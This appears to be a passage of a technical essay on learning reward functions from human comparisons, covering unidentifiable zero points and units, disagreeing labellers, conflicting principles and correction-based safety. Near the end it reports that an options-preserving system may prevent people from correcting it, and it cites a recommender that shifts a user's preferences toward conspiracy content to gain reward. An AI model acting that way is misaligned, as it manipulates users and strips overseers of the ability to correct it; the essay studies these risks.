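The claim that sensible explanations are longer rests on qualitative arguments, and a contrived programming language could make any explanation short. Even so, simplicity gives no reason to keep R and drop −R. If the initial probabilities came from simplicity alone, a set that covers 95 percent of the probability would have the same problem as one sized by p.

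### The zero point and the unit

Many differences between reward functions are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function each kind of data cannot detect, and which of these changes matter for a given use. One change that comparisons of complete episodes cannot detect is to add

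γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Over an episode, each state's number is added at one step and subtracted at the next, which leaves only −Φ for the starting state. If every possible starting state has the same Φ, all episodes gain or lose the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does no harm if the developer wants an optimal policy for the environment that the data describe.

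Maxmin, by contrast, compares the level of one reward function with the level of another. The next table keeps the factory robot's delivery reward at 10 for rushing and 0 for standing still, adds a constant to the damage reward, and lets the robot choose at random between the two actions.

| Constant added | Damage reward for rushing | Damage reward for standing still | Maxmin chance of rushing | Guaranteed value |
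|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 2/3 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 10 |

The log-odds that a labeller prefers standing still to rushing are 5 under every version of the damage reward, so no comparison can distinguish the rows. Yet the robot goes from never rushing to always rushing as the constant changes.

To fix the zero point, a designer has to name an outcome that is equally good under every candidate objective. The first row uses standing still as that outcome, and the last row uses rushing. Zhu and colleagues use their reference answer, and Laidlaw and colleagues set the average reward of the reference policy to zero. These conventions are reasonable, but each assumes that all the candidate objectives give something the same value, and the designer cannot check that assumption with comparisons.

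Minimax regret avoids the problem by measuring each reward function against its own best policy. It has the robot rush two times out of three, as in the third row, where both rewards have a highest value of 10. But regret still needs a common unit. Multiplying the damage reward by ten lowers the chance of rushing to one in six.

The Bradley–Terry model measures reward in units of log-odds. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this scale comes entirely from the assumed form of labellers' mistakes. Suppose one labeller prefers the better of two answers 95 percent of the time and another does so 73 percent of the time. Their log-odds are about 3 and 1. The first may care three times as much about the difference, or may care equally and be three times as attentive.

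If labellers never made mistakes, their comparisons would show only how they rank the answers. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for a short, a detailed and a very long answer would fit the same comparisons as rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Suppose a system had to choose between giving the detailed answer and tossing a coin between the other two, which is worth 1.5 on average. It would toss the coin under the first set of rewards and give the detailed answer under the second. Asking people to choose between such gambles would settle the relative spacing of the rewards but not their zero or unit, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

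Comparing stretches of behaviour of different lengths, including one of zero length, does reveal the zero point of the reward. A positive constant added to the reward at every step favours the longer stretch, so people's choices can reveal it. For the same reason, adding a constant can change the system's behaviour in a task that it can end. For example, a robot that gets an extra unit of reward for every step has a reason never to finish.

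### Moving to a new environment

A difference between two reward functions can be harmless where the data were collected but serious elsewhere. Suppose a crate that a worker moves is equally likely to arrive intact or broken. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 4 for an intact crate and −2 for a broken one. Both average 1, so the worker's choices are the same under both, and p stays at 50 percent. In a second factory, crates break nine times out of ten. The first reward function still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4.

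Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Whatever average values we choose for the actions whose consequences have different odds in the new environment, some reward function gives them those values there and still fits all the behaviour in the old environment. A set containing all such functions would put no limit on those values. The theorem concerns rewards that depend on what an action leads to, and data consisting of people's choices of action. Comparisons that show the labeller the finished result, with the crate intact or broken, would distinguish the two reward functions in the example.

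### When people want different things

The method also fails when labellers disagree, even though the data may distinguish their reward functions perfectly well. Suppose half of the labellers prefer longer answers with log-odds of 1, and the other half prefer shorter ones just as strongly. The longer answer wins 73 percent of the time in the first group and 27 percent in the second, so it wins half the time overall. A developer who pools the labels will fit a reward of zero for length. With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 10 percent, the set extends only 0.05 on either side of zero. It contains neither group's reward function, and more data narrows it further around zero.

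If the developer records who gave each label, more data will make the two estimates more precise, but they will remain 2 apart. A set meant to include both groups must therefore be at least 2 wide. A likelihood-ratio test between the groups' reward functions would make almost no errors on a sample of this size, but it makes no sense here to ask which one is true.

Economists have studied the related problem of experts who disagree about probabilities. In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010), a woman considers a business venture that would fail if the climate warmed by 3 to 4 degrees. She could guard against every expert's opinion, but then the number of experts on each side would make no difference. She would plan for a 40 percent chance of such warming whether nine experts estimated 40 percent and one estimated 10 percent, or the other way round.

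Instead, she can choose a set Λ of weights on the experts and value an action f at

J₀(f) = min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢ Jᵢ(f)

where Jᵢ(f) is the value that expert i gives the action. If she allows the lone expert a weight of up to 20 percent, she plans for 40 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second. Crès and colleagues derive the rule from a condition on unanimous judgments. One instance is that if every expert values an action at least as highly as the average of their values for two others, she does too.

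They also warn against shrinking the set by keeping only the probabilities that all the experts accept. If one expert puts the probability of an event at one half or more and another puts it at one half or less, the only probability they share is one half. The woman would then act as though she knew the odds, relying on what Crès and colleagues call "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts". A developer who kept only the reward functions acceptable to every group would make the same mistake, since greater disagreement could leave a smaller set.

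The choice of Λ is still a judgment. Crès and colleagues say it can reflect what the decision maker knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the longer answer is worth 1 to one group of labellers and −1 to the other, and the second group's weight can be as high as w. The guaranteed value is then 1 − 2w, so the system should write the longer answer only if w is below one half. Collecting more comparisons would not determine w.

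Averaging the values also requires them to have a common zero and unit. The experts' values meet this requirement because Crès and colleagues assume that the experts all share the woman's utility function and differ only about probabilities. Crès and colleagues cite several proofs that, under certain natural conditions, utilities and probabilities cannot be combined at the same time. People who disagree about objectives are closer to that harder case.

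### A single person's conflicting principles

Disagreement can occur within one person. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that some sets of appealing principles cannot all hold. In one case, four principles lead round in a circle:

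1. Start with a small population of very happy people. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If enough people were added, giving everyone the same low but positive level of welfare is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone's welfare a little, though still to a low level, is better.
4. The original population of very happy people is at least as good as this last one.

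Together these four steps make the original population better than itself, so any consistent ranking must break at least one of them. If someone spreads belief over several consistent rankings, the probabilities of breaking each step must add up to at least 1, so at least one step has a 25 percent or greater chance of being broken. Eckersley shows that, in general, a circle of n steps leaves at least one principle with a chance of 1/n or more of being broken. If a ranking may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked instead of breaking a step, it must leave at least two of the steps unranked, because if it left only one, the other three would determine how to rank that pair.

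This puts a lower bound on a set that covers a share of belief. With four steps, any set covering more than 75 percent must include a ranking that violates one of the principles. Learning from human judgments does not remove the bound, since people who accept all four principles will make choices that form a cycle. Giving up a principle does remove it, and some philosophers do this. Eckersley thinks that building such a choice into an AI system would be irresponsible while there is no consensus about which principle to give up. Eckersley suggests that a system act only when one option is more likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Someone must also choose that margin, and the bound concerns probabilities, so a developer cannot use it to decide how far apart two reward functions in the set should be.

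People also change their minds, sometimes because of the system itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before he is drawn in and at 100 afterwards. A system that maximizes his reward as he feels it at the time will show him the content if it has more than two steps. Over five steps the content earns −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. Labels from before and after Bob's change support different reward functions, and the system has influenced which labels exist. The paper compares eight ways to define alignment for people like Bob. All of them either risk unwanted influence or are so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing.

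### Whether there is a true objective to find

A confidence set is supposed to contain the true value of some quantity. Andrews and colleagues assume that the quantity a researcher wants to estimate has a true value even if her model is wrong. They think this assumption is natural for the effect of a medical treatment, because patients would still do better or worse with the treatment. They find it less natural for the parameters of a utility function, because it is hard to say what their true values would be if the model of choice were wrong.

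Suppose labellers' preferences form a cycle, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. No reward function fits these choices. If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers equal rewards. If the developer collects A–B and B–C pairs ten times as often as C–A pairs, the model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that people prefer A to C 65 percent of the time. If B–C and C–A pairs were the common ones instead, B would come first and A last. More data makes each fit more precise, but the fitted rewards still depend on how often the developer collected each comparison.

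One solution is to choose a target that is defined independently of the choice model, such as the share of users who would still approve of an answer after an hour of checking it. That share exists whether or not anybody's choices follow a reward function, and a developer could estimate it from a sample. Even well-defined quantities can become ambiguous, though. Andrews and colleagues note that if treating one person affects others, the average outcome without treatment could mean the outcome when nobody is treated or the outcome when half of the others are.

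### Shrinking the set by other means

The best reply to these cases is that nobody has to learn an objective from behaviour alone. Almost everyone would reject the idea that a labeller hates the answers they choose, and a developer can reasonably reject it too. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

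Assuming only that b is positive rules out −R but leaves the unit of reward undetermined. A more specific assumption, that b lies between 0.5 and 2, limits the true reward differences to between half and twice those fitted with b equal to 1. Further comparisons will not narrow that range, so the size of this part of the set depends entirely on the assumption.

| Assumption or evidence | What it can rule out | What it takes for granted |
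|---|---|---|
| People mostly choose what they value | Opposite reward functions | How rational people are, which their choices do not show |
| One outcome has the same value under every objective | Arbitrary constants | That the objectives agree about this outcome |
| Choices between gambles | Rewards in the right order but with the wrong spacing | That people follow expected utility |
| Choices in several environments | Reward functions that differ only in new conditions | That people want the same things and choose in the same way everywhere |
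| Limits on each person's weight | Extreme emphasis on one group | Whose views count, and a common unit for comparing them |

The third assumption conflicts with Ellsberg-type experiments, in which many people mishandle two-stage odds. The fourth has better theoretical support. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces ambiguity if each can distinguish objectives that the other can't. They expect data from several environments to help more than several kinds of data from one environment, because most kinds leave similar ambiguities.

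A system can also act before anyone has settled the objective, provided that people will correct it later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, suppose that a person reveals the true reward function with probability q at each step. Until then, the best policy treats each state as if its reward were

(1 − q) × average reward in the state + q × average of the best value attainable from it

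where both averages are over the designer's probabilities for the candidate reward functions, and future rewards are discounted by (1 − q)γ. The second term rewards keeping options open. If R and −R are equally likely, the first term is zero everywhere and only the options matter. Suppose that a system has to choose one of two irreversible actions, worth 1 and −1 under R and the reverse under −R. Choosing now is worth 0 on average, while waiting ten steps for the answer is worth 0.90 if the discount factor is 0.99. If the answer never comes, the system can do no better than maximize the average reward.

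Turner bounds the worst-case loss without using probabilities. If people correct the system within t steps, and it needs at most k more to get back to where it started, it loses at most a share 1 − γ^(t+k) of the difference between the best and the worst outcome. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that share is about 10 percent when t + k is 10 and 63 percent when it is 100. The bound covers every reward function, so the designer doesn't have to size a set. But it holds only if the system can undo its mistakes. Turner abandons worst-case regret for environments where it can't, because the criterion is too restrictive there even if people correct the system perfectly.

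Both results also assume that the system does not interfere with the correction. Turner and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for keeping its options open may prevent people from correcting it. Both results require the person to have a settled reward function to reveal, but Bob has none, and neither do the labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
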